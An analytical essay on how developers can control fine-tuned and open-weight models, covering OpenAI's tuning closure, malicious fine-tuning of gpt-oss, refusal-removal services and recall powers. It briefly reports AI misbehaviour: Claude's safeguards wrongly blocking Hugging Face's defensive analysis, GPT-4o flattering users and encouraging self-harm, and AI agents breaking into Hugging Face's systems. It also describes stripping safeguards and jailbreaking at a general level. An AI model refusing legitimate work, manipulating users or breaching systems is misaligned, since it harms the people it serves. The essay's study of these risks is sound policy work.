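The closure still affected safety. Since May 7, new organisations have been unable to start fine-tuning jobs on OpenAI models, so an attacker can no longer retry a failed safety test from a dozen new accounts. The attacker would need an organisation that had fine-tuned before and was still active, and could get into one by stealing its access key. That is harder than signing up, and the number of such organisations fell again in July.

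### Models that customers could never tune

OpenAI made a more powerful choice before the closure, when it decided which models customers could fine-tune. By June 2026 it had released GPT-5.5, but its guide to supervised fine-tuning listed only the three GPT-4.1 models, the newest of which dated from April 2025. Sawers reports that OpenAI won't add any models during the closure. OpenAI's *Changelog* records the release of the GPT-5.6, GPT-6 and GPT-6.1 models between July and October but doesn't mention fine-tuning for any of them.

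Withholding a model from fine-tuning avoids most of the difficulties with the other control actions, because the developer doesn't need to recognise a harmful file, choose a threshold for a safety test or read anyone's conversations. It also keeps customers from making the model more skilled at dangerous work, a change that OpenAI's 13 categories wouldn't detect. This matters more for stronger models, which start specialist training from a higher level of skill.

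Withdrawing access also prevents legitimate uses, which are harder to count than wrongly refused files. A customer whose file OpenAI refuses can complain on a forum, and someone could count the complaints. But a hospital that would have trained GPT-6 to read pathology reports never submits a file, so no count of false positives includes it. OpenAI hasn't said that it kept its newer models closed to fine-tuning for safety, and the reasons it gave for ending the service could explain that choice equally well.

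There are options between offering a model to everyone and withholding it. In 2025, OpenAI opened o4-mini to reinforcement fine-tuning only for verified organisations, The Decoder reported. OpenAI now also specialises some models itself. It sells GPT-6 Rosalind, a model for life-science research, to organisations it has approved, and GPT-6 Cyber, a model for finding and testing security flaws, through a programme for approved defenders. OpenAI chooses both the training data and the customers for these models. Rosalind might do what a drug company once hoped to achieve by fine-tuning, but nobody is likely to build a special model for a chain of clinics that wants its own tone and rules for passing patients to a nurse.

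### What other companies still offer

Sawers reported in May 2026 that Google and Anthropic still let business customers fine-tune closed models despite OpenAI's closure. Anthropic offered this through Amazon's cloud. Microsoft also lets customers fine-tune models from several developers, including the French company Mistral.

| Service | What customers can tune | Source |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini, for active existing customers, until January 6, 2027 | OpenAI, November 2026, and OpenAI, June 2026 |
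| Microsoft | OpenAI's GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, GPT-4.1 models and o4-mini | Microsoft, May 2026 |
| Microsoft | Mistral Nemo, Ministral-3B and Mistral Large, and some Llama and Phi models | Microsoft, May 2026 |
| Amazon | Anthropic's Claude | Sawers, May 2026 |
| Google | Gemini | Sawers, May 2026 |

Only the entry for OpenAI describes late 2026, and the others may have changed since May. Sawers, who writes for Tessl, a company that sells tools for AI coding agents, covers Google and Anthropic in one sentence and does not say which versions customers can tune. If Anthropic still limits fine-tuning to small models such as Claude 3 Haiku, it has made much the same choice as OpenAI without closing the service.

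### What customers lose

Customers can't move their tuned models elsewhere when OpenAI retires the base model. TecAdmin notes that OpenAI doesn't redirect requests for a retired model to a newer one, so the clinics' website would get an error for every question. An error is better for patients than bad advice, but the clinics may not learn of the deadline in time if OpenAI's warning email goes to a contractor who left a year ago.

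Some of the loss is money already spent. In the thread about the closure, a customer with models tuned from GPT-4.1 mini asked whether the money and computing had been wasted. The clinics paid little for training, so their loss is mostly labour. They rewrote the poor replies, tested the result and built their website around it, and they will have to do much of that again with a different model.

OpenAI advises customers to replace tuning with better instructions, and many can afford to. Suppose the clinics' tuned assistant needed 1,000 tokens of instructions and examples with each question, and an untuned model needs 5,000 to do as well. At 2,000 questions a day, that adds 8 million tokens. OpenAI recommends GPT-6 Luna as the replacement for all four models it retires in January. Luna costs $0.10 per million input tokens, so the clinics would pay about 80 cents more a day. On the same assumptions,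 a customer on the scale of Indeed, with 20 million messages a month, would pay about $8,000 more a month, or less with OpenAI's discount for text repeated across requests.

Digital Matters warns that the switch may not go smoothly. GPT-6 Luna costs less per token than the four models it replaces, but by default it reasons before it answers, which adds tokens and delay. It can also break older software that lets the model operate other programs, which is how the clinics' assistant books appointments. The clinics would have to check again that the assistant passes symptoms to a nurse. OpenAI has also scheduled its testing tool, Evals, to shut down on November 30, 2026, six weeks before it retires the models, and refers customers to another product.

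Some customers can't replace tuning with instructions. In *What will happen to the fine tuned projects on Open AI portal*, a customer who uses a tuned GPT-4.1 to create fictional characters says that instructions and retrieval (looking up relevant documents and adding them to each request) don't produce a consistent personality. This customer can't retrain on a newer OpenAI model, because none is open to tuning. OpenAI recommends only ordinary base models as replacements for tuned ones.

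Customers also depend on OpenAI from day to day to keep their tuned models running. On February 19, 2026, a company reported that all its tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini models, which it was using in a live product, had suddenly begun to fail, while the base models worked normally. It could wait or fall back on the base models without its fine-tuning, but it had no copy of the tuned models to run itself.

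Microsoft has announced a longer schedule for some of the same models. A Microsoft employee posting as davevoutila (2026) wrote in *Announcing extended support for Fine Tuning gpt-4o and gpt-4o-mini* that support for tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini models ends on March 31, 2027, and support for tuned GPT-4.1 models ends a year after training does. OpenAI's customers would have to train their models again on Microsoft's service from their own data. For GPT-4o, they had to become Microsoft fine-tuning customers by March 31, 2026, more than six months before OpenAI announced the January date.

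A customer can avoid this kind of deadline by training a model whose weights are public and keeping the result. Sawers notes that OpenAI's closure does not affect this option. With such a model, the creator of fictional characters could keep using the same characters for as long as a suitable computer was available, without needing anything from the model's developer.

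## Publishing the weights instead: OpenAI's gpt-oss models

On August 5, 2025, while customers were still tuning its closed models, OpenAI released the weights of gpt-oss-120b and the smaller gpt-oss-20b for anyone to download and change. It directs people to the files on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. The smaller model takes up 12.8 GiB, so it would download in under 20 minutes over a 100-megabit connection and fit on a cheap memory stick.

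OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) states that after release, attackers could retrain the models to stop refusing harmful requests or to be better at causing harm, and OpenAI could neither add safeguards nor revoke access.

The clinics might still prefer gpt-oss for privacy and because it handles health questions well. On HealthBench, a test of realistic health conversations, gpt-oss-120b scored 57.6%. OpenAI's o3, then one of its strongest closed models, scored 59.8%, and GPT-4o scored 32%.

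But the clinics would have to do some of the safety work that OpenAI does on its own service. OpenAI warns that developers may need extra safeguards to match its hosted products. One test checked whether a user could get the model to break a standing instruction. The larger gpt-oss model followed the instruction 78% of the time, compared with 91.7% for o4-mini, a closed model. The rule about passing symptoms to a nurse might be an instruction of this kind, so the clinics would probably want a second program to check the assistant's answers.

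### Tuning the model for harm before release

Because OpenAI could not intervene after release, it tried to find out in advance what an attacker could turn the model into. Developers of open-weight models had usually reported how often the published version refused unsafe requests, which reveals little about a retrained version. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, OpenAI researchers Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned the model as an attacker might, an approach they call malicious fine-tuning.

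The researchers imagined an attacker with technical expertise, good training software, specialist data and a computing budget of at least a million dollars, but without the ability to build a model like gpt-oss from scratch. They used OpenAI's own best training methods, which most real attackers don't have. They removed the larger model's refusals without harming its other abilities, then trained one version for biology and another for hacking. OpenAI has not released either version. The study left out AI that speeds up AI research, the third danger OpenAI tracks, because the model was far from the threshold and the researchers doubted that a little more training would change that.

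OpenAI compared the biology version of gpt-oss with o3, whose refusals it had also removed, and with three Chinese open-weight models, DeepSeek R1, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking. The comparison with o3 mattered most for the decision to publish the weights, because OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below its "High" level of biological capability. A tuned gpt-oss that did worse than o3 would probably be below that level too.

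| Biology test | Expert score | Tuned gpt-oss against the experts | Tuned gpt-oss against o3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long answers on the stages of creating a biological threat | About 20% | Better | Worse |
| Specialist practical knowledge, multiple choice | 80% | Worse | One point better |
| Finding errors in published laboratory procedures | 54% | Worse | Worse |
| Finding errors in procedures that are not online | 36.4% | Worse | Worse |

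The researchers set the expert scores in different ways, so the rows can't be compared. The first row also overstates what the model learned in training. The published gpt-oss scores about zero on that test because it refuses to answer, so part of the improvement came from removing the refusals. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biotechnology risks, ran four more tests. On average, the tuned model did about as well as o3 and three to five points better than DeepSeek R1 with a web browser.

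The hacking version improved much less. The researchers trained it on 264 challenges from security competitions and tested it on harder ones written for professionals. It scored three points below o3 in the model card's results, and its gain over the original gpt-oss was within the margin of error. In five simulated computer networks, no model completed an attack without help. According to Wallace and colleagues, the tuned model mostly failed for general reasons, such as managing its time badly or abandoning a working approach too soon.

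An attacker can also keep trying. The researchers estimated that the model would need 367 attempts at each professional challenge to solve 75% of them at least once. Someone searching a private copy of a program for flaws might be able to make that many attempts, but doing so on a live system would probably alert the defenders.

### Why OpenAI released it, and the objections

Before releasing gpt-oss, OpenAI asked whether an attacker could raise it to High capability in biology or hacking. The company's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that even OpenAI's own training had not done so. OpenAI also asked whether the release would significantly advance what open-weight models could do in biology. It thought not, because on most of the tests at least one existing open model came close to the tuned gpt-oss. In the same month, OpenAI launched GPT-5, which it treated as High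 capability, without releasing its weights.

The second answer depended on timing, because gpt-oss would have looked like more of an advance if OpenAI had finished testing a few weeks earlier. OpenAI first compared gpt-oss mainly with DeepSeek R1, and SecureBio found that the tuned gpt-oss generally did better than R1. Qwen 3 Thinking and Kimi K2 came out during the tests, and their results supported the conclusion that gpt-oss added little.

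When developers compare each release only with existing open models, small gains can also add up. Suppose the best open model scores 34% on the test of published laboratory procedures, and each developer considers a gain of four points too small to matter. After five such gains, open models would reach the expert score of 54%. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge this problem and say that developers should also consider a model's absolute level of risk. OpenAI's first question does consider absolute risk, but the answer is useful only if the threshold for High is well chosen.

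That threshold is the main concern of METR, a research organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities and one of three outside reviewers of the study's methods. METR's *gpt-oss methodology review* (2025) reports that OpenAI said it had set internal biology thresholds in advance, but did not share them or its reasoning. Outsiders can therefore check that the tuned model usually scored below o3, but not how far either model was from the High threshold.

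The review was also narrow. OpenAI accepted only recommendations it could carry out within 14 business days, and METR did not assess whether OpenAI should release the weights at all. METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement and removed a reference to an earlier draft at OpenAI's request, though it says its conclusions did not change. According to METR's own table, OpenAI adopted eight of its 17 recommendations, including five of the six METR considered urgent.

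Another gap in the review is harder to close. METR points out that OpenAI did not ask it to consider an actor with more resources than the study assumed, such as a biology start-up that does major retraining and then publishes the result. Even if the start-up meant no harm, a novice could then download a model they could never have trained themselves. If the start-up had instead fine-tuned a model on OpenAI's own service, it would have no weights to publish.

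Wallace and colleagues also list technical limits. Their training data was small and covered only some skills, and they gave the model simple tools. A better-equipped attacker might get more out of it, and later attackers will have better tools for a model that OpenAI can't take back. But the researchers did not retrain the rival open models, so they probably underestimated what those models can do, which supports OpenAI's view that gpt-oss added little.

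Some critics objected to releasing the weights at all, regardless of the test results. In *OpenAI's GPT-OSS Is Already Old News*, the blogger thezvi argues that OpenAI was right to stop publishing weights but then gave in to pressure.

OpenAI relied on the study again in its *gpt-oss-safeguard technical report*, which covers two later open-weight models it made by tuning gpt-oss to classify content. OpenAI used no additional biology or hacking data, so it decided that the earlier worst-case estimate still applied. This is reasonable, but it also carries over any mistake in the original estimate.

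### What a developer can still do after release

OpenAI can still enforce its licence after publishing a model's weights. It released gpt-oss under Apache 2.0, a standard open-source licence, together with a usage policy. Apache 2.0 lets anyone use, modify, sell and pass on the model, and OpenAI can't revoke it from people who keep to its terms. To act on a breach, OpenAI would first have to learn of it, and it receives no logs from copies running on other people's computers. It would then have to identify someone to sue, which is easier with a chain of clinics than with an anonymous user.

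The developer can also ask websites to take copies down. Meta tried this in 2023 with LLaMA, whose weights it had shared only with approved researchers. About a week after the announcement, someone posted a link on the forum 4chan to a torrent of the weights. A torrent is a way of sharing files in which everyone who downloads a file can also supply it to others. Meta sent takedown requests, and some copies and download tools disappeared from the sites it contacted. But the torrent had no central host that Meta could ask to remove the weights, and people went on downloading and tuning the model. In July 2023 Meta published the next version, Llama 2, for anyone to download.

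Meta had grounds to object to copies of LLaMA, because whoever leaked it had no permission to share it. OpenAI would have a weaker case, because the gpt-oss licence allows other people to upload copies. If OpenAI decided that gpt-oss was dangerous, it could delete its own files from Hugging Face, but it could only ask sites to remove other people's copies. A site might agree as a favour or because of its own rules.

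A third option is to delay or withhold the next model. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Z.ai, a Chinese developer, held back the weights of GLM-5.3 for safety testing because the model had become better at finding and exploiting software flaws. A year earlier, in August 2025, hacking had been the less worrying of the two risks in OpenAI's study. A delay gives the developer time to test the model and others time to fix flaws it could find. But a delay is temporary, and it doesn't affect earlier models that people already have.

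Finally, the developer can warn people and publish a corrected version. Suppose OpenAI discovered that gpt-oss tended to give dangerous advice about insulin after ordinary fine-tuning. The clinics would have to notice the warning, download the new version and train it again on their 1,000 conversations. Until they did, the assistant would keep giving the dangerous advice.

Developers of open-weight models can also receive reports from outsiders, but they can do less with them. According to CBS News, the security company Mindgard got Moonshot's open-weight model Kimi 2.6 to drop its restrictions and told Moonshot, but received no reply. Moonshot could have used the report to improve its next model or change any copy on its own servers, but it could not have changed the copies already on other people's servers.

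### Modified copies and a company that sells access

Many people have used this freedom to remove models' refusals. WXXI News' *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026) counted over 6,000 models on Hugging Face in May 2026 whose makers had removed the refusals with one common technique, up from about 600 in 2024. CBS News found that by October a search for the technique's name returned more than 8,000. Removing refusals used to require an expert, but automated tools now do it.

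These numbers measure supply better than use. One original model can appear many times, in different sizes or file formats, and some copies may never have been downloaded. According to The Insider's *FT*, a Russian-language summary of a Financial Times report, the maker of one tool says people have used it to produce more than 3,500 modified models, which have been downloaded more than 13 million times in total. That averages about 3,700 downloads per model, but the count is the toolmaker's own, and one person can download a model many times.

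Most of these users presumably want fewer refusals for ordinary reasons. Hosted models refuse some harmless requests, and security researchers need help with attacks so they can defend against them. Nobody can measure how many users have worse aims, because the copies run on private computers.

Abliteration, a start-up in Palo Alto, California, now sells online access to modified models. It launched its latest main model on August 31, 2026, according to Gizmodo's *While AI Industry Frets Over Safeguards, One Company Is Building a Model*. Abliteration made it by removing the refusals from GLM-5.3, whose weights Z.ai had published that same month after the delay for testing. Z.ai may have learned a lot about its model from the testing, but within weeks customers could use a version that no longer refused, without downloading it.

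SC Media's *Abliteration.ai launches service for uncensored AI models* relays a TechCrunch report in which a co-founder, named only as Devon, says the service lets defenders move quickly by imitating attackers. Critics warn of misuse. In October, Wright (2026), in *Abliteration Launches Cheaper Version of Its ‘Unrestricted AI‘*, reported a lower-priced version. Days earlier, researchers had disclosed two serious flaws in PHP, the programming language behind about seven in ten websites, which gave both defenders and attackers an obvious use for the service.

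Abliteration runs the model itself, so it has most of the control that Z.ai gave up. A spokesperson told Gizmodo that its models won't write descriptions of child sexual abuse or self-harm. Z.ai controls none of this, and Abliteration has little commercial reason to add more limits because its customers are paying for fewer. In *Guardrails Under Test*, Hadley (2026) suggests imposing legal duties on companies that run models for others and testing, before an open release, how well a model resists this kind of modification. Hadley runs Tech Against Terrorism, an organisation that works against terrorists' use of the internet.

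Researchers have tried to build models that resist modification, with mixed results. Wallace and colleagues expect that safe open releases will need such methods if models keep improving. Kyle O'Brien's team reported in 2025 that leaving dangerous biology out of a model's original training data made it resist up to 10,000 steps of later training on that subject, though the model could still use the information if someone included it in a question. Methods applied after a model's main training have been less reliable. A study led by Xiangyu Qi found that some of them failed when testers made small changes to the attack. For gpt-oss, OpenAI cut several biology datasets by about half, but the model still did as well on biology tests as o4-mini, which was trained without such a cut. This suggests that partial filtering does little, but it doesn't contradict O'Brien's result, because halving the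 data is a much weaker step than removing it.

### What an EU recall could reach

Article 93 of the AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, gives the European Commission the power to request that a provider restrict the availability of a general-purpose model, withdraw it or recall it. A general-purpose model, such as GPT-4.1 or gpt-oss, can do many different tasks. The Act defines withdrawal and recall only for AI systems, meaning finished products such as the clinics' assistant. Withdrawal stops further supply, and recall aims to get a product back, take it out of service or disable it.

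If the words mean the same for models, a recall of a hosted model could be complete. Suppose the clinics are in Germany and use a tuned GPT-4.1. OpenAI could block requests from the EU on the day it agreed to comply, which would stop the assistant and every other version of GPT-4.1 tuned for use there. The January retirement will have the same effect worldwide. In a recall, Microsoft would also have to block the versions on its own service.

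For gpt-oss, withdrawal could work partly and recall hardly at all. OpenAI could stop offering the weights in Europe and ask Hugging Face to do the same, which would make them harder for new users to find. Copies uploaded by other people would stay online until the sites removed them, and any copy the clinics had already downloaded would keep working. To get the assistant switched off, an authority would have to find out that the clinics were using gpt-oss, then use whatever powers it had over them directly.

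People who modify a model are mostly outside this power. Under the Commission's 2025 guidelines, someone who changes a general-purpose model becomes its provider only if the change uses more than about a third of the computing that went into training the original. OpenAI trained gpt-oss-120b for 2.1 million hours on H100s, a type of Nvidia chip, so the threshold for that model would be roughly 700,000 chip-hours, or $1.4 million at an assumed $2 an hour.

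| Who changes gpt-oss-120b | Chip-hours, on assumed figures | Share of the original training | Becomes a provider? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The clinics, training on 1,000 conversations | 10 | 0.0005% | No |
| An attacker who spends $1 million | 500,000 | 24% | No |
| An attacker who spends $5 million | 2.5 million | 119% | Yes |

Both attackers' budgets are within the range that Wallace and colleagues assumed for their worst case. The rule spares the clinics duties meant for companies like OpenAI, and a much lower limit would burden thousands of small businesses. But the amount of computing used is a poor measure of danger. Removing a model's refusals can take a few minutes, according to WXXI News, so it uses far less computing than any limit that would spare the clinics.

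The rule would probably exempt Abliteration too, if the company only removes refusals, though other parts of the Act may apply if it sells in Europe. The US federal government has a voluntary scheme for checking new models before release, and Gizmodo reports that the scheme exempts open-source models. If an authority ordered Abliteration to stop, the company could switch off its hosted model within the day, as OpenAI could with a tuned GPT-4.1, but people could still download the thousands of modified models on Hugging Face.

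## Closed service and published weights compared, action by action

The clinics could build much the same assistant by tuning GPT-4.1 on OpenAI's service or by tuning a downloaded copy of gpt-oss. The table lists what the model's developer can do in each case, and leaves out the controls held by whoever runs a downloaded copy.

| Action | Access | Whether and when the developer can act | Feedback it needs | How it fails |
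|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing who may tune | Closed | Before each job | The customer's identity and record | Thieves use stolen keys, and banned users return under new names |
| | Published | Only before release, by sharing the weights with approved users | Evidence about each approved user | One approved user leaks the weights |
| Screening training data | Closed | Before training | The file, and the grader if there is one | It misses harm spread across a file and refuses harmless files |
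| | Published | Never for users' files, though the developer can filter its own data before release | Knowledge of which data teach which skills | A user supplies the missing information later |
| Testing the tuned model | Closed | After training, before use | The model's answers, and ideally the file | It misses rare failures and those that depend on wording |
| | Published | Only before release, on versions the developer tunes itself | Scores for those versions | A later attacker has better tools or more data |
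| Monitoring use | Closed | Throughout use | Logs, and codes for end users | Logs expire, or the customer has zero retention |
| | Published | Only through indirect signs | Outside reports and public copies | Private copies leave no trace |
| Banning an account | Closed | After a violation | Evidence that ties requests to the account | The model has already helped |
| | Published | Never, because users need no account | None would be enough | Does not apply |
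| Withdrawing a model | Closed | At any time | A credible report, or nothing for a planned retirement | Harmless customers lose service too |
| | Published | At any time, but only from the developer's own servers and download page | Knowledge of where other copies are | Existing copies keep working |
| Repairing a model | Closed | Once someone finds the fault | The cause, and a test that detects it | The repair hides the fault from ordinary tests |
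| | Published | Once someone finds the fault, by publishing a corrected version | The same, plus reports from users | Users keep the old version |

Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that developers should treat an open-weight model as dangerous at a lower level of ability than a hosted one, because developers can take so few actions after release. A release reaches every kind of user at once, and a professional team can strip out the safeguards and publish the modified model for people who couldn't have removed the safeguards themselves. The advice is more persuasive because Z.ai, which publishes the weights of its own models, wrote the framework with the safety organisation Concordia AI.

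A developer can still learn a little about how people use its model after releasing the weights. Tse and colleagues suggest watching for abuse of similar hosted models, checking the modified copies on public sites, and building identifying signals into the weights so that people can trace a copy to its source. They concede that these methods would miss most use.

The difference is clearest when a developer needs to repair a model. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, and outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI restored the previous version. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) contrasts this with gpt-oss-120b, which people were downloading more than 3 million times a month and which OpenAI could not roll back.

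But restoring a base model probably wouldn't repair the versions that customers had already tuned from the faulty one, because each has its own weights. OpenAI would have to retrain those versions. It could do so without the customers' help, since it keeps their training files until they delete them.

### Limits on users, limits on uses, and shutdown

*Deployment Corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) adapts methods from cybersecurity to AI models that turn out to be dangerous after release. It lists five categories of response, which fit into three groups.

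| Group | Responses | What remains without a host |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on users | Block or approve particular users, and cap the number of requests, users or applications | Nothing the developer can enforce |
| Limits on uses | Filter answers, shorten the text a model can process, retract a tuned model, or forbid high-stakes uses | A ban written into the licence, and any skill the developer left out before release |
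| Shutdown | Take the model off the market, cut its power, or delete it | Deletion of the developer's own copies |

All five categories depend on a host who runs the model and controls access to it. O'Brien and colleagues call these restrictions "largely unenforceable" for open-source models. But the host doesn't have to be the original developer. Abliteration can limit or shut down the modified models it runs, and the clinics can do the same with an assistant on their own server.

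A host can also respond without shutting a model down. O'Brien and colleagues recommend mild responses, such as filtering answers, when evidence is weak, and shutdown only when it is strong. If OpenAI suspected that the clinics' assistant gave bad advice about medicines, it could block answers about doses while patients kept booking appointments, so a mistaken suspicion would do little harm.

O'Brien and colleagues worry that companies will hesitate to withdraw a model that many customers depend on. Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay after 16 hours and Meta withdrew its science model Galactica after three days, before many businesses had built on either. A developer that shuts down a popular model may lose customers to a less cautious competitor. O'Brien and colleagues therefore advise developers to put the right to restrict a model into their contracts, and to require customers in critical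 fields to have a fallback, which for the clinics could be a telephone line to a nurse.

### A harmful model discovered after thirty days

Suppose the clinics' tuned assistant goes live on March 1 and answers 2,000 questions a day. One answer in a thousand tells a patient to double up on a missed dose. By the time a pharmacist reports the error on March 31, about 60 patients have received the advice.

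If the assistant runs on OpenAI's service, OpenAI can disable it that day. It should also disable the saved checkpoints, because the clinics could otherwise switch to an earlier version with the same fault. It can then search its logs for the 60 or so dangerous answers. It has to search soon, because it normally deletes records after 30 days and the conversations from March 1 are almost that old.

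The logs identify patients only by the codes that the clinics attach to each request. The clinics can generate the code for each of their patients, find the codes that match the 60 conversations and call those patients. If the clinics have a zero-retention agreement, OpenAI may have no conversations to search, and the clinics would need their own records.

O'Brien and colleagues distinguish containment, which stops the harm from spreading, from remediation, which fixes its cause. Disabling the assistant is containment. For remediation, the clinics would have to find and correct the old replies about missed doses in their file, and OpenAI would have to retrain and retest the model. OpenAI can also check whether other customers used the same file.

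If the assistant runs on the clinics' own server, OpenAI can do none of this and may never hear about the problem. But the clinics can switch the assistant off just as quickly. Their records, if they kept any, would contain the patients' names, so they could make the calls without matching codes. Published weights are therefore not much of a disadvantage on day thirty if the operator is honest and learns of the fault.

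The disadvantage is much larger if the clinics have also published their tuned model for other clinics to use. At 100 downloads a day, there would be 3,000 copies by March 31. Hugging Face could remove the page that day, but the copies would keep working, and many of the people running them might never see a warning.

Whether a model is offered as a closed service or its weights are published, no one can undo a dose that a patient has already taken. O'Brien and colleagues give the more serious example of a user who gets the design of a dangerous pathogen from a model and circulates it. Closing that user's account would then be too late to contain the design, although tighter limits could stop other users from getting one.

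### Tuning firms that return the weights

Some services fall between the two forms of access. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) describes access as a spectrum, from models used only inside a company to fully open releases, and places the critical boundary at the point where anyone can download the weights. A firm that tunes an open-weight model for a customer starts with weights anyone can download and delivers a version that the public can't.

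Crusoe, a cloud company, offers a fine-tuning service for gpt-oss and for models from the Qwen, DeepSeek and Gemma families. According to Help Net Security's *Crusoe brings serverless fine-tuning to AI model development*, the customer uploads data and Crusoe runs the training. The customer can then use the tuned model on Crusoe's servers or download its weights and run it anywhere. Crusoe records which data and settings produced each model.

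During training, Crusoe has almost everything OpenAI has: the customer's file, the job record, the base model and the tuned model. It could run a file check, a safety test or an auditing agent, though Help Net Security does not mention Crusoe doing any of these. Once the customer downloads the weights, Crusoe can no longer monitor or disable the model, but its records would help an investigator trace a harmful copy's origin.

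Checks at this stage would stop only some people. A skilled team that Crusoe turned away could rent computers and train the same open-weight model itself, but a novice who chose Crusoe because it handles the technical work might not be able to.

Thinking Machines Lab has a similar service called Tinker. At launch it supported open-weight models from companies such as Meta, according to The Decoder's *Ex-OpenAI CTO Mira Murati introduces Tinker*. In July 2026 the company published the weights of its own first model, Inkling, and also offered it for tuning on Tinker. Its *Model Acceptable Use Policy* (2026) covers both Tinker users and people who download the weights. If a Tinker user breaks the policy, the company can presumably close the account. But the policy will be as hard to enforce on private computers as the gpt-oss licence.

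A developer can also move from a closed service to published weights in stages. Z.ai first let approved security partners test GLM-5.3 in controlled settings, then sold access over the internet, and published the weights last. While it was selling access, it had the controls of a closed service and could still have decided not to publish the weights. Tse and colleagues point out that a developer can open a closed model later but can't reverse that decision.

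People can also copy some of a closed model's abilities without obtaining its weights, by training another model on its answers (distillation). The developer can ban the accounts involved, but it can't remove what the distilled copy has learned, and the copy keeps working even if the developer retires the original. The copy may also lack the original's safeguards, since people who collect answers for training have little reason to collect refusals.

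Distillation is also an ordinary way to build models. In the last phase of training Inkling, Thinking Machines Lab used data generated by Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 and other open models, according to Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026). A developer that bans an account for distillation is usually enforcing its terms of use, and the copying isn't necessarily dangerous.

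### Whether closed tuning is already as risky as weight release

Stanford HAI argues in a policy brief that closed models become nearly as risky as open ones when customers can fine-tune them. In the 2023 experiments behind the brief, fine-tuning on ten harmful examples undid the safeguards of GPT-3.5 Turbo as easily and cheaply as those of Llama-2-Chat, an open-weight model. Stanford HAI advises policymakers to focus on how people use models rather than whether the weights are public.

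OpenAI has added checks since then, so the experiments are weak evidence about its service today. But even the auditing agent that Egler and colleagues built missed almost half of the harmful jobs. Someone determined could probably still use a closed service to make a harmful model.

The brief compares how hard it is to make such a model but leaves out what happens after someone has made it. Suppose a fraudster tunes a model to write 1,000 scam messages a day. By day 30 it has written 30,000, whether the weights are closed or public. If the developer of a closed model then disables it, the total stays at 30,000 unless the fraudster gets another model past the checks. If the fraudster downloaded the weights, the developer can't disable the model, and the total reaches 365,000 after a year.

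The fraudster also can't give anyone else access to the closed model except by sharing the account, and the developer can cut off everyone using that account by closing it. With open weights, one person able to make a harmful model can pass it on to thousands of people who couldn't make it themselves.

None of this helps if a single answer is enough to cause the harm. A model that produced a workable pathogen design on its first day would have done the damage long before day thirty. For such harms, Stanford HAI is nearly right, and a closed tuning service is only as safe as the checks made before a model is used. The ability to shut the model off makes a large difference for fraud, harassment or bad medical advice, which do more damage the longer they continue.

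### Whether strict checks drive customers to open models

A customer whom OpenAI refuses can download an open-weight model instead. If open-weight models are nearly as good, strict checks may do little except move customers, including malicious ones, to models whose use nobody can monitor.

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks progress in AI, found that the best open-weight models had lagged the best closed ones by four months on average since January 2026. The average gap was 8 points on its index, which combines many tests into one score. That is about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Epoch AI had earlier estimated the lag at three months. In June 2026, *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) used a different index and found that GLM-5.2 matched a closed model released 3.4 months earlier.

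Other measurements show a longer lag. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that on hacking skills, the best open-weight model in October 2026 matched closed models from six to seven months earlier. *How far behind are open models*, a post on the forum LessWrong, compares public tests with private ones that developers can't see, and finds that the public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two. On that basis, a four-month lag would be closer to eight months. The post also warns that the gap could be overstated, because some companies that run open models for testers may run them badly.

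For fine-tuning, published weights should be compared with the closed models that developers let customers tune, not with the best closed model. The newest model OpenAI listed for fine-tuning was GPT-4.1.

| Model | Access | Released | Score on Epoch AI's index |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | Closed, open to customers' tuning | April 2025 | 137.6 |
| gpt-oss-120b | Published weights | August 2025 | 140.8 |
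| Kimi K2.6 | Published weights | April 2026 | 151.6 |
| GPT-5.5 | Closed, never opened to customers' tuning | April 2026 | 158.2 |

The index's margins of error are too wide to separate the first two scores, but Kimi K2.6 is clearly ahead of GPT-4.1. An attacker whom OpenAI turned away in mid-2026 could therefore have downloaded and tuned a stronger model, so strict checks on GPT-4.1 could do little to keep dangerous abilities from that attacker. Not offering GPT-5.5 for tuning could do more, for perhaps four to eight months.

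Tse and colleagues counter that the largest open-weight models take a lot of computing power and expertise to run and tune, so the risk comes mainly from well-resourced groups. Services such as Crusoe's weaken this argument by supplying both. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) add in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the programming and agent tasks that made Anthropic's models a commercial success. This has made switching to open models realistic for ordinary businesses too.

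Those businesses, including the clinics, aren't trying to evade safety tests. A test that finds a fault in the clinics' assistant protects patients however good the open-weight models are. But the clinics might leave if OpenAI refused their harmless file without giving a reason, and their next assistant might go into use untested. The migration argument is therefore strongest against checks that turn away many honest customers. Nobody appears to have measured how many refused customers have moved.

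### What central control costs

In July 2026 a group of technology companies published an open letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (Microsoft, 2026), urging US policymakers not to restrict open-weight models prematurely. More than 270 companies and organisations had signed it by August 3. The signatories argue that open weights let customers control their own data and avoid dependence on one provider, that competition lowers prices, and that a few closed models create "single points of failure".

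The clinics have reason to agree, because on OpenAI's service they face unexplained refusals, sudden faults and the retirement of GPT-4.1. With a downloaded model they would avoid these problems but would have to maintain the server.

Wrong refusals can also hurt security. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026, Hugging Face tried to analyse the attack with Claude models. Claude's safeguards misclassified the work as an attempted attack and blocked it, so the company turned to open-weight models, CBS News reports. This fits the letter's claim that defenders need models as capable as the attackers'.

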